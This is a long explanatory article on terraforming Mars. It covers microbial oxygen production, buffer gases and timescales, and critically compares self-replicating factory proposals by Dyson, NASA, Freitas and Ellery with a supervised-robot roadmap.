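Ultraviolet light is another problem that can be solved locally. Cyanobacteria, the photosynthetic bacteria that many plans would send first, stayed viable in a laboratory test at a dose that Braude and colleagues convert to 0.0025 watts per square metre. They estimate that the Martian surface receives 1.5 to 2 watts per square metre of the same kind of radiation, at least 600 times as much. A thin screen would protect microbes, but they could live only beneath it, and the oxygen supply depends on how much of the planet photosynthetic life covers. The most likely first outdoor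 habitats are lakes permanently covered by ice, like those in Antarctica's Dry Valleys, because the ice lets some light through and evens out the temperature.

The nitrate in the soil could help feed a first generation of organisms, though Stork and DeBenedictis point out that it has been measured at just two sites. DeBenedictis and colleagues expect Martian rocks to release phosphate faster than rocks on Earth do. Keeping those nutrients in circulation is harder, because when organisms rot, some of their nitrogen escapes into the air, and specialised bacteria have to capture it again. Martian air has only about 0.2 millibars of nitrogen, so those bacteria would work slowly. On Earth, factories fix the nitrogen for about half of agriculture, and Mars might need them too.

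Perchlorate might even be useful, since some microbes on Earth break it down and give off oxygen. Nobody has tested whether they could do this in real Martian soil.

Larger plants could not grow until the air held enough oxygen for their seeds and roots, which need between 20 and 60 millibars of it. Braude and colleagues modelled the order in which species could arrive. At a total pressure of about 30 millibars, lichens and mosses could grow in the Hellas basin, where the air is thickest. At about 60 millibars, crops and a cold-hardy Siberian pine could grow in the lowlands, and people near the equator could go outside with an oxygen mask but no pressure suit. These are best cases, because the model leaves out water supply and soil chemistry, and its main results ignore radiation.

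### Where the oxygen comes from, and where it goes

In simplified form, photosynthesis is

CO₂ + H₂O → CH₂O + O₂,

where CH₂O stands for the sugars and other organic matter in a living thing. The oxygen comes from the water, which Mars has in abundance. Making 100 millibars would use up a layer about 3 metres deep, out of roughly 35 metres if the known ice covered the planet evenly.

Breathing, decay and fire reverse photosynthesis by combining organic matter with oxygen to make carbon dioxide and water. A mature forest can therefore add almost no oxygen to the air over a century, even though it produces oxygen every day. Oxygen builds up only if some of the organic matter stays buried where oxygen can't reach it.

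Burying organic matter also buries carbon, which is scarce on Mars. Each carbon atom accounts for one molecule of oxygen, so the known 20 millibars of carbon dioxide could yield at most 20 millibars of oxygen. Reaching 100 millibars would require using the same carbon at least five times.

Some microbes could return the carbon in organic matter to the air as carbon dioxide. They break the matter down using iron oxides or sulphates in place of oxygen. The iron and sulphur in these compounds, which chemists call electron acceptors, then hold the electrons that came from the water. The altered iron and sulphur would have to stay buried, because they would consume oxygen if the air reached them. Nobody knows whether Mars has enough accessible iron oxide, sulphate and carbonate for this. If it doesn't, DeBenedictis and colleagues say, people will never breathe unaided on the surface without expensive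 imports from beyond Mars.

Other losses are easy to overlook. In Biosphere 2, a sealed complex in Arizona where eight people lived from 1991 to 1993, oxygen fell for months before anyone understood why. Microbes in the rich soil were consuming oxygen and giving off carbon dioxide. Plants could have turned that gas back into oxygen, but the building's concrete absorbed much of it first. Kite and colleagues cite the case as a warning about failing to account for solids, but they still put such geological effects among the low-consequence risks and note that minerals take up oxygen slowly. That may understate the risk for a project that has to keep its oxygen for thousands of years.

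### How much oxygen, and what to mix it with

DeBenedictis and colleagues aim for an atmosphere with 100 millibars of oxygen, which is probably too little to breathe. Water vapour takes up about 63 millibars inside a person's lungs whatever the pressure outside. In 100 millibars of pure oxygen, that would leave about 37 millibars for the oxygen. By the same measure, a climber on the summit of Everest gets about 56 millibars, which Stork and DeBenedictis quote as "very near the limit for human survival".

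Their own target of 150 millibars would leave about 87 millibars. Braude and colleagues are even more cautious and expect people to breathe outdoors only once the average pressure passes 150 millibars, starting at the lowest elevations.

Most of Earth's air is nitrogen, a buffer gas that adds pressure and slows fires without reacting much. Mars has no obvious supply of such a gas. In *Terraforming Mars*, Turyshev uses the example of 500 millibars of nitrogen, which would have a mass of 1.9 × 10¹⁸ kilograms. Extrapolating from measurements at a single site, Braude and colleagues estimate that all the nitrate in the soil would add only about 0.01 millibars. Some models predict a buried reserve worth 60 millibars, but no mission has found it. On Turyshev's figures, importing the full 500 millibars would take at least 770 terawatts for 1,000 years, nearly 40 times the world's present power use.

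The alternative is to live without a buffer gas, in thin, nearly pure oxygen. Stork and DeBenedictis argue that 150 millibars is below the flammability limit, and note that Apollo 7 used pure oxygen at more than twice that pressure for ten days. They concede that plastics and similar materials would probably burn somewhat more easily than on Earth. However, a supervised cabin is weak evidence about the fire risk on a planet with forests. Kite and colleagues treat the need for a buffer gas as unsettled, and warn that rising oxygen could, over centuries, make the dusty surface and air explosive.

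Thicker air would at least stop more radiation. Martian gravity is weak, so it takes more gas to produce a given pressure, and 100 millibars would put 2.7 tonnes of air above each square metre, compared with the roughly 10 tonnes above each square metre of Earth. Stork and DeBenedictis calculate that 12 millibars would stop most particles from solar storms, and that 100 would shield people from cosmic rays about as well as 2.4 metres of soil. They compare the remaining dose to the dose on the International Space Station, while DeBenedictis and colleagues compare it to the dose on an airliner.

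Oxygen also forms ozone, and according to simple models, 20 millibars of oxygen could be enough to reduce ultraviolet light to Earth's level. Braude and colleagues caution that chlorine and water vapour might destroy the ozone. Even if it survived, this protection would arrive only after the pioneers had done much of their work.

### Why estimates run from 1,000 to 100,000 years

At 3.9 × 10¹⁵ kilograms per millibar, 100 millibars of oxygen has a mass of 3.9 × 10¹⁷ kilograms. Kite and colleagues estimate that 8 square kilometres of microbial habitat could supply 4,000 tonnes of oxygen a year, or 500 tonnes per square kilometre. That matches the growth of Arctic tundra, which they use as a rough upper bound. If all 144 million square kilometres of Mars did as well, the time needed would be

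3.9 × 10¹⁷ kg ÷ (500,000 kg × 1.44 × 10⁸ per year) ≈ 5,400 years.

Reaching 150 millibars would take about 8,100 years. Both figures are optimistic, because they assume that tundra covers even the mountains and ice caps and that all the organic matter stays buried. If only a tenth of it stayed buried, the 5,400 years would become 54,000. If one part in a thousand did, roughly the fraction on Earth, they would become 5.4 million.

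Stork and DeBenedictis estimate in their main text that reaching 150 millibars of oxygen would take 10,000 years. In a supporting note, they calculate 7,500 years, assuming that the whole planet is as productive as a boreal forest. They appear to have counted oxygen atoms instead of molecules, which contain two atoms each. Correcting that and not rounding up the growth rate gives about 4,700 years.

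The older estimate is much longer, at perhaps 100,000 years. *Making Mars habitable* (McKay, Toon and Kasting, 1991) proposed that plants could make an oxygen-rich atmosphere in that time if something kept the carbon out of circulation, according to a passage reprinted in Science Frontiers. The magazine Nautilus explains the reasoning behind a figure of that size. Earth's biosphere stores only 0.01 per cent of the sunlight it receives, averaged over oceans, deserts and forests. Tundra at 500 tonnes per square kilometre would store about 0.15 per cent of the sunlight at Mars. A single leaf can store about 5 per cent, and if the whole of Mars could match that, making the atmosphere would take a few hundred years.

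A scenario in Universe Today is nearly as fast. In it, people spread and harvest plants that produce 150 millibars of oxygen in about 1,000 years. The table compares these assumptions as if life covered the whole planet and no oxygen were lost.

| Assumed growth | Oxygen per square kilometre per year | Years to 100 millibars |
|---|---|---|
| Harvested plants, Universe Today | 4,000 tonnes | 700 |
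| Boreal forest, Stork and DeBenedictis | 850 tonnes | 3,200 |
| Arctic tundra, Kite and colleagues | 500 tonnes | 5,400 |
| Earth's average efficiency, Nautilus | 32 tonnes | 84,000 |
| Poor tundra, low case in Braude and colleagues | 26 tonnes | 105,000 |

Nearly all of the disagreement is therefore about how well plants and microbes would grow. Early growth would probably be near the bottom of the table. Braude and colleagues count only the areas that are habitable in their model, and estimate at most 7 × 10¹² kilograms of oxygen a year at a pressure of 18 millibars. By 30 millibars, lichens and plants could raise that to as much as 10¹⁴ kilograms a year. Raising the pressure from 18 to 30 millibars would take 500 to 7,000 years, and they expect shortages of water and nutrients to slow it further.

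Machines could split water directly, and they would use sunlight more efficiently than plants do. They would have to vent the leftover hydrogen to space or store it underground to keep it from recombining with the oxygen. By Turyshev's formula, making 100 millibars of oxygen in 1,000 years would take at least 182 terawatts, about nine times the world's power use. Braude and colleagues see scale as the obstacle, because solar panels can't copy themselves. In *Terraforming Mars and Venus Using Machine Self-Replicating Systems (SRS)*, Freitas proposed using self-replicating factories and estimated that the job would take about 330 years.

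### A timetable of stages

The dates below assume that each stage works, but nobody has shown this for most of them. Each stage also needs the equipment from the stages before it.

| Time from the start | What could change | What has to be running |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Ice melts under membranes, and sealed domes fill with oxygen | Membranes, water traps, electrolysis or crops, and a search for Martian life |
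| Decades | Large areas have a warm season, microbes grow in ice-covered lakes, and the pressure doubles if reflectors heat the pole | Particle factories with their mines and power plants, reflectors, and climate monitoring |
| Centuries, at best | Lichens and mosses spread outdoors as the pressure nears 30 millibars | Soil treatment, nitrogen recovery, and burial of organic matter |
| Millennia | Crops and trees grow in the lowlands at about 60 millibars, and people breathe outdoors somewhere above 150 | Nitrogen supply, fire control, and protection of everything buried |

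Some of these changes would last without maintenance. Mars loses gas to space so slowly that Stork and DeBenedictis consider the loss negligible over at least 100 million years. Microbes that spread outdoors might also be impossible to remove, so Kite and colleagues would wait to release them into large warmed areas until society has committed to a large population on Mars.

Keeping Mars warm would require constantly replacing the haze. If particles last a year, maintaining it for 5,400 years would take about 27 billion tonnes of aluminium. If the factories stopped, most of the haze would be gone within a few years, the lakes would freeze again, and oxygen production would nearly stop. Kite and colleagues count both water and a society's ability to keep critical systems running among the resources the project would depend on.

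## The case for self-replicating factories

Ships from Earth could not deliver enough equipment for a project of that size. Supporters of self-replicating systems would instead send one seed factory and let it copy itself, using Martian rock and sunlight, until there were enough factories to work on the whole planet. The shipping cost would depend on the weight of the first factory, not the size of the project. Landing a 100-tonne factory would cost $10 billion at today's advertised price, or $200 million at the price that Kite and colleagues hope for.

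A working group at a 1979 NASA workshop compared the two approaches for the Moon. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes the group's example, in which 100 tonnes of machinery had to make a million tonnes of solar cells. This would take 6,000 years if the machinery made only solar cells, but less than 20 if it first made more machinery. Robert Freitas has written much of the history of this idea and is also one of its main advocates, so his accounts are sympathetic.

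### From von Neumann to Dyson

The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to work seriously on machines that copy themselves. He imagined a machine with an arm, surrounded by spare parts and following instructions on a tape. It picks up parts, throws back the wrong ones and joins the right ones until it has built a second machine. It then copies the tape into the new machine and switches the new machine on. Because it copies the tape without interpreting it, the tape doesn't have to include a description of itself. This avoids the endless series of descriptions within descriptions that sceptics argued such a machine would need. Living cells similarly both follow and copy the instructions in their DNA.

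Von Neumann later worked out a rigorous version on a grid of cells, each of which can be in one of 29 states. According to *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), he proved that a machine on this grid could carry out any computation and build any machine made of the available parts, including itself. Self-replication therefore involves no logical contradiction. But the proof doesn't cover mining or smelting, because the parts come ready-made. The more complete the parts are, the less work the machine has to do to copy itself. For example, a robot that only had to push a fuse into an otherwise complete robot would count as copying itself.

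Freitas and Merkle quote at length from a lecture at Princeton in February 1970 in which the physicist Freeman Dyson applied the idea to Mars. In his scenario, a small rocket carries one machine to Enceladus, an icy moon of Saturn, where the machine copies itself from the local ice and dirt. Its descendants are miniature solar sailboats that each carry a block of ice to Mars. The falling ice heats the air until rain returns and oceans begin to grow. Dyson thought Enceladus had enough ice to keep Mars warm for 10,000 years.

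The energy in Dyson's story is roughly right. He took Enceladus to have 5 per cent of the mass of Earth's oceans, or about 7 × 10¹⁹ kilograms. Ice that coasted inward from Saturn's orbit would hit Mars at about 9 kilometres per second. Spread over 10,000 years, the impacts would release heat at about 9 × 10¹⁵ watts, around 70 per cent of what is needed to warm Mars by 35 K. They would also leave enough water to cover the planet to an average depth of nearly 500 metres. Freitas later called the trip to Enceladus a needless complication, because Mars already has more than enough water and something would still have to split the water to release its oxygen.

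Dyson's other examples were set on Earth. In one, a machine made mostly of silicon and aluminium spreads across American deserts, consuming rock and generating electricity. The law permitting this requires each machine to record the original landscape and restore it if the site is abandoned. In another, a poor country buys an "egg machine" that grows into a complete set of basic industries, on condition that people stay out of the area while it grows.

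Dyson (1977) later described his sketches of the future as deliberately oversimplified thought experiments. He explained that physicists use such experiments to expose the absurdities in a theory. He seems to have believed in this one, though. In *The World, The Flesh, and the Devil* (2002), a reprint of a text from 1972, he argued that self-reproducing machines belonged on the Moon, on Mars and among the asteroids, where they could not damage Earth's ecology. He also wrote that their programs would always remain under human control, but did not explain how.

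### NASA's lunar factory

Robert Frosch, who ran NASA at the time, took up Dyson's idea in a speech in September 1979. He believed the technology already existed and that engineers could develop a replicating machine in a decade or so. The leaders of a 1980 NASA summer study on automation planned to avoid the subject, but Frosch joined the discussions and insisted that somebody examine it. Four participants, including Freitas, then formed a separate team.

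The team designed a factory for the Moon. A ship would land a 100-tonne seed, and robots would level the ground and pave a disc 120 metres wide. Other robots would scoop soil from a ring-shaped pit around the edge. A chemical plant would use acid to separate the soil into useful materials, and furnaces and lasers would turn those into parts. Robots would assemble the parts under a canopy of solar cells that covered the whole site. The factory would need a year to unpack and another year to make 100 tonnes of its own components.

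The team called its numbers crude estimates. The seed would have a mass of 63 to 146 tonnes and need 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts of power, with 1.7 megawatts as the nominal figure. The team assumed a one-year copying time and then estimated what equipment a factory would need to meet it, but every later calculation about Mars depends on that assumption.

The design did not require full autonomy. Freitas and Gilbreath also describe versions in which workers on Earth control the factory directly, a computer handles routine work under human supervision, or people live inside the factory and help it reproduce. For the largest projects, however, they found it hard to imagine anything less than a factory that supplied all its own materials and energy and ran with almost no outside direction.

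Terraforming Mars was one of those projects. The team calculated that 36 years of growth would produce enough equipment to release 220,000 tonnes of oxygen a second from silicon dioxide in the crust. In another 60 years, that would give Mars about 100 millibars of oxygen. Solar satellites would supply the power, about 10¹⁷ watts.

This version would not work as described. To reach that output, a 100-tonne seed that makes its own mass in a year would have to double 36 times, producing about 69 billion seeds' worth of machinery. If each of these took up a circle 100 metres wide, together they would need almost four times the area of Mars. The power is an even bigger problem, because nearly all of it would end up as heat. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, releasing 10¹⁷ watts at the surface would raise the average temperature of Mars to nearly 70 °C.

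NASA never funded a follow-up. Frosch left the agency when a new president took office in 1981, and team member Georg von Tiesenhausen formally proposed more research, without success.

### Freitas's calculation

Freitas returned to Mars in *Terraforming Mars and Venus Using Machine Self-Replicating Systems (SRS)*. His web copy gives the year as 1985, but Freitas and Merkle date the paper to March 1983, which fits the journal's volume number. He kept the 100-tonne seed and the one-year copying time, rounded the power down to 1 megawatt, and gave each factory a circle of ground 50 metres in radius. He also stopped the growth when the factories covered the planet. That sets the maximum number:

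1.44 × 10¹⁴ m² ÷ 7,854 m² ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁰ factories.

How long it takes to reach 18 billion depends on how the factories share the work. In the simpler case, each factory builds one complete copy of itself every year, so the number doubles annually. If N is the number of factories and T is the time in years, then

T = 1 + log₂N.

The 1 is the year the seed takes to unpack, and log₂N is the number of doublings. Reaching 18 billion takes 34 doublings, or about 35 years including the unpacking.

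In the faster case, all the factories work together on the next one. Two factories need half a year to build a third, three need a third of a year to build a fourth, and so on. Freitas writes the total as

T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N.

For large numbers, this sum is close to the natural logarithm of N plus 0.58, which gives about 24 years for 18 billion factories. The number of factories multiplies by about 2.7 each year instead of doubling, much as savings grow faster when a bank adds interest continuously instead of once a year. The formula leaves out the year for unpacking, so a fair comparison adds it, giving about 25 years against 35 for simple doubling.

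Freitas and Gilbreath tabulate both kinds of growth:

| Working years | Factories, simple doubling | Factories, fastest growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 83 |
| 10 | 512 | 12,367 |
| 15 | 16,384 | 1.8 million |
| 20 | 524,288 | 272 million |

Once the factories cover Mars, they stop copying themselves and start releasing oxygen from the soil. A minimum breathable atmosphere of 150 millibars needs 6 × 10¹⁷ kilograms. Freitas assumes that a factory can make oxygen at the same rate as it makes machinery, 100 tonnes a year, so the time needed is

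6 × 10¹⁷ kg ÷ (100,000 kg × 1.8 × 10¹⁰ per year) ≈ 330 years.

Including the growth phase, the project would take about 350 years. Freitas thinks oxygen should be much easier to make than a factory. If the factories could produce oxygen more than 4.4 times as fast, the project would take less than a century.

### How far to trust the growth formulas

The faster formula describes a limit that real factories could not reach. Taken literally, it would require 18 billion factories scattered across a planet to cooperate to finish the last one in less than 2 thousandths of a second. Simple doubling is more believable and adds only about ten years.

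Neither formula includes physical limits. In the same paper, Freitas uses the faster one to calculate that replicating machines could turn the Sun's entire mass into machinery in 59 years. He concedes that such times might be too short by a factor of 10 to 100.

Crowding is one limit the formulas leave out. Two other participants in the 1980 study, Taneja and Walsh, pointed out that a factory surrounded by its own copies has no room to build another. Growth would then happen mostly at the edges and slow sharply. The design team replied that roads and supply lines could keep the inner factories useful, and calculated that the machines would not need to spread faster than a few metres an hour. That seems reasonable for flat ground, but much of Mars is cratered or steep.

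Darkness would also slow the factories' growth. In NASA's table, each working year takes two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory on the Moon stands idle at night. Freitas drops that adjustment, although Mars has nights too. Restoring it would lengthen the growth phase to about 50 years at the fastest rate and 70 by simple doubling. That is still short compared with the 330 years of oxygen production, so the bigger question is whether there is enough power to make the oxygen.

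### Whether there is enough sunlight

At 1 megawatt each, the finished factories would use 1.8 × 10¹⁶ watts. Mars absorbs about 125 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over day and night, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ watts over the whole planet. The factories would therefore have to turn all the sunlight Mars absorbs into electricity. Even if they used full power only during the day, their panels would have to convert about half of it, while good commercial panels convert a little over 20 per cent.

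The error probably arose because Freitas borrowed the figures from a lunar design. Sunlight is more than twice as strong at the Moon as at Mars. A lunar factory that covered its site with solar cells might get 1 megawatt by day, but a site of the same size on Mars could not supply that much.

Panels covering all of Mars and converting 20 per cent of the absorbed sunlight would produce about 3.6 × 10¹⁵ watts, a fifth of what Freitas assumed. Freitas puts the theoretical minimum for making the oxygen at about 5 × 10¹⁴ watts for 330 years, based on 10 megajoules per kilogram. That appears to be the energy needed to split a kilogram of rock. Only about half the weight of silicon dioxide is oxygen, and the share is smaller in iron oxide, so a kilogram of oxygen would take two or three times as much energy. A better minimum is therefore about 25 megajoules per kilogram, or 1.4 × 10¹⁵ watts, which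 is still less than the panels would produce.

The available power is still above that minimum, so the sunlight problem doesn't rule out a timescale of centuries. The number of centuries depends on how much energy the factories would use in practice, including for digging, crushing and hauling. The table assumes that all the power from a planet covered in panels that are 20 per cent efficient goes into making oxygen.

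| Energy per kilogram of oxygen | Years to 150 millibars |
|---|---|
| 25 megajoules, roughly the minimum for rock | 130 |
| 60 megajoules | 320 |
| 100 megajoules | 530 |
| 315 megajoules, what Freitas allows for a kilogram of factory | 1,700 |

Freitas's estimate of 330 years could therefore be right if the whole process used no more than about 60 megajoules per kilogram. But the factories would also have to replace themselves as they wore out. With a fifth of the planned power, each would need about five years to build its replacement. If a factory lasted ten years, half of the planet's power would go into replacements, and every duration in the table would double.

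Splitting water would take about 15 megajoules per kilogram of oxygen, less than splitting rock. Freitas calculates that it would use 23 per cent of the water that scientists then thought Mars had and produce 8 × 10¹⁶ kilograms of hydrogen, which even as a liquid would fill a cube 100 kilometres on each side. He thinks releasing the hydrogen into the air would be too dangerous, because it would take about 10,000 years to escape to space. Splitting rock leaves behind solids, which are easier to store.

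Even if the oxygen were produced on schedule, people could not go outside without protection. Oxygen traps little heat, so Mars would still be far below freezing. Freitas also sets aside the shortage of nitrogen, and his plan leaves the existing carbon dioxide in the air, at a pressure that some researchers consider poisonous. His calculation covers only oxygen production, but that is the part of terraforming that would take living things thousands of years.

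### Stopping long before the planet is full

Self-replicating factories could be useful while covering only a small part of Mars. The 1980 team recommended growing their number only until they could meet demand, then switching them from copying themselves to making products. Keeping the planet 35 K warmer with an engineered aerosol would take about 5 million tonnes of aluminium particles a year if each particle lasts a year. If each factory could make 100 tonnes a year, 50,000 factories would be enough, and simple doubling would reach that number in about 17 years. Even with five times as much land for solar panels as Freitas allowed, the factories would cover only about 2,000 square kilometres, less than the area of Luxembourg.

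A smaller number of factories would also be easier to supply with parts they couldn't make themselves. If 1 per cent of each factory's mass had to come from Earth, covering Mars with factories would require 18 billion tonnes of imports. Building 50,000 would require 50,000 tonnes, which the $35 billion annual shipping budget in the 2026 roadmap could pay to ship in less than three years.

At this scale, however, ordinary factories might work as well. Self-replication has a clear advantage only if a factory makes about its own mass of particles in a year. The industry would then have to weigh 5 million tonnes, which would take about 280 years to ship. A plant built for one product might make 30 times its own mass in a year, and ships could deliver enough of those plants in about nine years. The case for self-replication is therefore strongest for making an atmosphere, which needs the most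 machinery and is the task engineers are furthest from being able to do.

### Ellery's economic case

In *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value* (2017), Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, argues that self-replication also changes the economics of very long projects. Investors value future income less than present income. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, $1 million that arrives in 30 years is worth about $57,000 today. An ordinary factory has a fixed output, so the present value of its income falls with each year. Ellery argues that the output of a self-copying factory would grow much faster than the discount. If output doubles every year and the discount rate is 10 per cent, the present value of each year's output is about 1.8 times that of the year before.

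Ellery expects even faster growth than Freitas. Each of his machines would make two copies every six months, tripling the number twice a year, and he calculates that there would be 2 million factories on the Moon in about six years. That total appears to count earlier machines more than once, since thirteen triplings give about 1.6 million. With NASA's one-year copying time and simple doubling, the same period would produce fewer than 50. He estimated that a prototype would take six years and $12 million to $15 million, and that a version for the Moon would take another two or three years.

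Ellery's argument is more convincing about costs than about income. One seed could spread the cost of a single launch over a huge amount of production. But more output brings in more money only if somebody buys it, and the customers are on Earth. He suggests selling energy, which satellites could beam down, but admits that he failed to attract investors because the work was too far from producing anything to sell.

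The factories would stop multiplying after a few decades, when they run out of land, but people might have to wait another three centuries for the air. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, $31,000 of benefit 350 years from now is worth about $1 today. Replication can make the project cheaper, but investors would still put little value on a result that distant. People who support terraforming for the sake of future generations would reject this discounting, with or without Ellery's argument.

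Ellery has also made a more modest proposal for Mars, with Muscatello, in *Provisioning the Naked Astronaut with Bounty on Mars using Robotic Self-Replicators* (2020). They would land one 10-tonne machine before any people arrive. The machine would copy itself, then build the habitat and perhaps the rocket that takes the crew home. They insist that it must make all its own parts, including motors and electronics, and say that anything less avoids the hardest part of the problem.

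*Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) instead describes landing as little as 12 tonnes of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years. At first, people would operate the equipment remotely, and it would make only some of its own parts. It would become self-sufficient and autonomous in stages. This plan seems safer, because an early failure would still leave some useful machines, and people could correct mistakes before the system ran by itself.

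### What Mars would gain and lose

Freitas claims several advantages for replicating machines besides the single delivery. Engineers could reprogram them as plans changed, and they could survive conditions that would kill living things. He also expects them to need less research than microbes, which scientists would have to engineer specially for Mars. The research advantage depends on someone first developing a replicating factory for the Moon, which no one has done.

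The biggest benefit he describes is that, once the oxygen was made, Mars would still have factories able to make more than a trillion tonnes of goods a year, several hundred times the 1980 team's estimate of the world's annual industrial output. With a realistic amount of sunlight, they would make closer to a fifth of that, which would still be enormous. The factories would also have their own power supply and a vast stock of refined metal. Terraforming with microbes would leave only a layer of green plants.

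The factories would destroy the existing surface of Mars. Freitas calculates that they would dig up the whole planet to an average depth of about 4 metres. This is probably too low, because it implies that the soil is about 60 per cent oxygen by weight. At a more realistic 45 per cent, the average depth would be more than 5 metres, and deeper still if the factories failed to extract all the oxygen. The iron left behind would also have to be kept away from damp air, or it would rust and remove some of the oxygen from the air.

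Freitas counts the digging as an advantage. He writes that the machines could dig in chosen patterns, leaving behind seabeds, roads, underground farms or 6 million kilometres of canals. They might even move enough rock from the Tharsis volcanoes, whose weight unbalances the planet, to steady the tilt of its axis. People who want to study Mars, or to find out whether anything lives in its soil, would see the same digging as destroying the evidence.

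Ownership is less certain. Ellery cites an American court ruling that a farmer who bought Monsanto's patented soybeans could not freely grow and use later generations of them. He infers that whoever owned the first replicating machine would keep rights over all its descendants, and calls this "a worrisome prospect". Patents usually last about 20 years, so those rights might expire before the factories had covered Mars, but the owner could still control the programs that run them.

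Dyson's desert machines had to record the original landscape and restore it if they left. Freitas's plan has no such requirement. Rebuilding the shape of the land would not bring back the original soil, because the soil's oxygen would be in the air that people were breathing.

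## The case for supervised robots and living systems

In the 2026 roadmap by Kite and colleagues, robots run factories whose main parts come from Earth, people decide whether each stage goes ahead, and only the living things multiply. The machines could be much simpler than Freitas's because none would have to build another machine like itself.

### Building in stages

Engineers would begin on Earth by building a prototype factory and testing it in chambers that imitate Mars. Kite and colleagues think $150 million is a credible cost, based on the number of people working on Blue Alchemist, a comparable project at the rocket company Blue Origin. To pass, the prototype would have to show that a factory could run for 30 years on consumables weighing less than 20 per cent of the original equipment.

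A pilot factory on Mars would come next, probably after the first people had landed. It would extract raw material and make particles, and a later release would confirm warming on a small scale. People would wait for that result before deciding whether to try climate experiments on a region or the whole planet. The roadmap budgets about $3 billion for the pilot factory but says elsewhere that the cost is unknown. For comparison, it notes that developing Starship has cost more than $5 billion.

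The timetable for these steps starts when someone commits to a human base on Mars, which nobody has yet done. The decision to build the pilot factory would come within two and a half years of that commitment, after about $50 million of design work and the production of particles by the kilogram. The decision on climate experiments would come five to ten years after the commitment, by which time the project would have spent several billion dollars.

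Astronauts on Mars could also operate nearby robots with almost no signal delay, so the pilot factory would not have to handle every problem without human help. Kite and colleagues rate the failure of robotic manufacturing as an unlikely but serious risk. Calling failure unlikely seems optimistic, since they also say the manufacturing needs robots far more capable than any now used in space.

Wind would spread the particles around the planet wherever the factories were, so many sites could work in parallel. Kite and colleagues see this as an opening for international cooperation, since different countries could run different sites. Having many sites would also limit the damage from a breakdown, because the others would maintain the haze while robots repaired the failed one.

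New equipment could leave Earth only about every 26 months, when Earth and Mars are well placed. The wait would slow the work, but it would give engineers time to correct a design before shipping more of it. Over the same 26 months, self-copying factories that doubled in number every year would more than quadruple, and the copies would repeat any fault in the original design.

### How much machinery warming would take

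The roadmap's most detailed hardware estimate is for making carbon particles from Martian air. Each unit would have a 400-kilogram electrolysis plant and about 500 kilograms of equipment for making graphene disks. It would make about 10 tonnes of carbon and release 27 tonnes of oxygen a year. Some of these units would be useful to a base anyway, since about 150 could supply enough oxygen for 10,000 people.

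Warming Mars by 35 K would take about 200,000 units:

200,000 × 0.9 tonnes = 180,000 tonnes.

They would use about 5 gigawatts of power. Spread over 35 years, the shipments would come to about 5,100 tonnes a year, less than a third of what the roadmap's $35 billion budget could deliver. The roadmap's shipping price is based on roughly 100 tonnes per Starship, so each launch window would need about 110 ships and about 1,200 launches, including refuelling flights. That would be a huge effort, but it would not need a factory that copies itself.

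It would still need robots. Someone or something would have to install an average of 16 units a day for 35 years. If each finished unit broke down once a year, about 550 would need repair every day.

The 18 billion factories in Freitas's *Terraforming Mars and Venus Using Machine Self-Replicating Systems (SRS)* would weigh 1.8 trillion tonnes, 10 million times the roadmap's estimate. But Freitas's factories have to make an atmosphere, while the roadmap's 200,000 units only have to produce about 2 million tonnes of particles a year, or 11 times their own weight. If those units vented all their oxygen, they would need about 72 million years to produce 100 millibars. Shipped robots might therefore be enough to warm Mars, but they could not make its air breathable on any useful timescale.

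#### How firm the 180,000 tonnes is

The estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The electrolysis plant exists only as a design scaled up from the MOXIE experiment, and Kite and colleagues say the 500 kilograms assumed for the remaining equipment may be too low.

The estimate also depends on the particles lasting a year. If they lasted a tenth of that, the project would need 1.8 million tonnes of hardware, and shipping it over 35 years would take nearly three times the annual budget. If clumping cut the graphene disks' lifetime to one day, the hardware would weigh about 66 million tonnes. People would then have to give up on these particles or make most of the machinery on Mars, which would revive the case for self-replication.

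The 180,000 tonnes also leaves out the solar panels. Kite and colleagues calculate that 500 megawatts would take 5,000 tonnes of the ultralight panels that one company advertises, so 5 gigawatts would take about 50,000 tonnes. But the panels that have flown in space are at least 14 times as heavy per square metre. Using those would raise the weight of the power supply to at least 700,000 tonnes, and the total would exceed what the shipping budget could deliver in 35 years.

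Making the panels on Mars would avoid this problem. The roadmap's main cost estimate assumes that robots can do this, and the cost would double if they couldn't. The plan therefore already depends on making one of its major parts locally, although that is far from making all of them.

Wear could matter just as much. If each unit lasted only ten years, replacing 200,000 of them would take 18,000 tonnes a year, the whole shipping budget. The 20 per cent limit on consumables would hold replacements to about 1,200 tonnes a year. A fleet that can't copy itself therefore has to be very durable, or robots must be able to repair it with few imported parts.

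Metal particles might need less hardware than carbon ones. For about 4 K of warming, Kite and colleagues estimate 10,000 tonnes of hardware for magnesium and around 17,500 for carbon. The laboratory evidence for metal is also better, but the robots would have to run a mine as well. The roadmap recommends simple processes with few consumables. According to the roadmap, early systems that fall short could cost several times as much.

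### Why let organisms do the growing

Living things already copy themselves, as designers of self-replicating factories hope their machines will. An algal cell uses sunlight to turn carbon dioxide, water and minerals into another cell. Kite and colleagues point out that, in suitable conditions, organisms can assemble themselves from basic elements and grow exponentially without human intervention.

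Self-replication is much harder for machines, partly because they need electronics. Wordsworth and Cockell argue in *Self-sustaining living habitats in extraterrestrial environments* (2024) that most designs for self-replicating spacecraft are far more complex than a habitat that grows. Making silicon for computer chips takes temperatures above 700 °C in the first step and sterile, closely controlled conditions in the later ones, while a cell needs neither.

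*Integrating resource utilization and bioregenerative life support systems for sustainable space exploration*, a review of biological manufacturing in space, rates Mars as better than the Moon for microbes that feed on carbon, because the Martian air gives them unlimited carbon dioxide. On the Moon, people would have to rely more on recycled waste.

What these organisms lack is somewhere to live. Wordsworth and Cockell calculated whether materials that organisms make could hold in enough pressure for liquid water. In a thin-walled sphere, the stress on the wall is

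σ = pr / 2t,

where p is the pressure inside, r is the radius and t is the thickness of the wall. For a habitat 10 metres in radius with a 1-centimetre wall and 100 millibars inside, the stress is 5 megapascals. Clear plastics made from seaweed sugars can take 10 to 40. With a wall that leaks very little, the habitat would take about 13,000 years to lose most of its gas.

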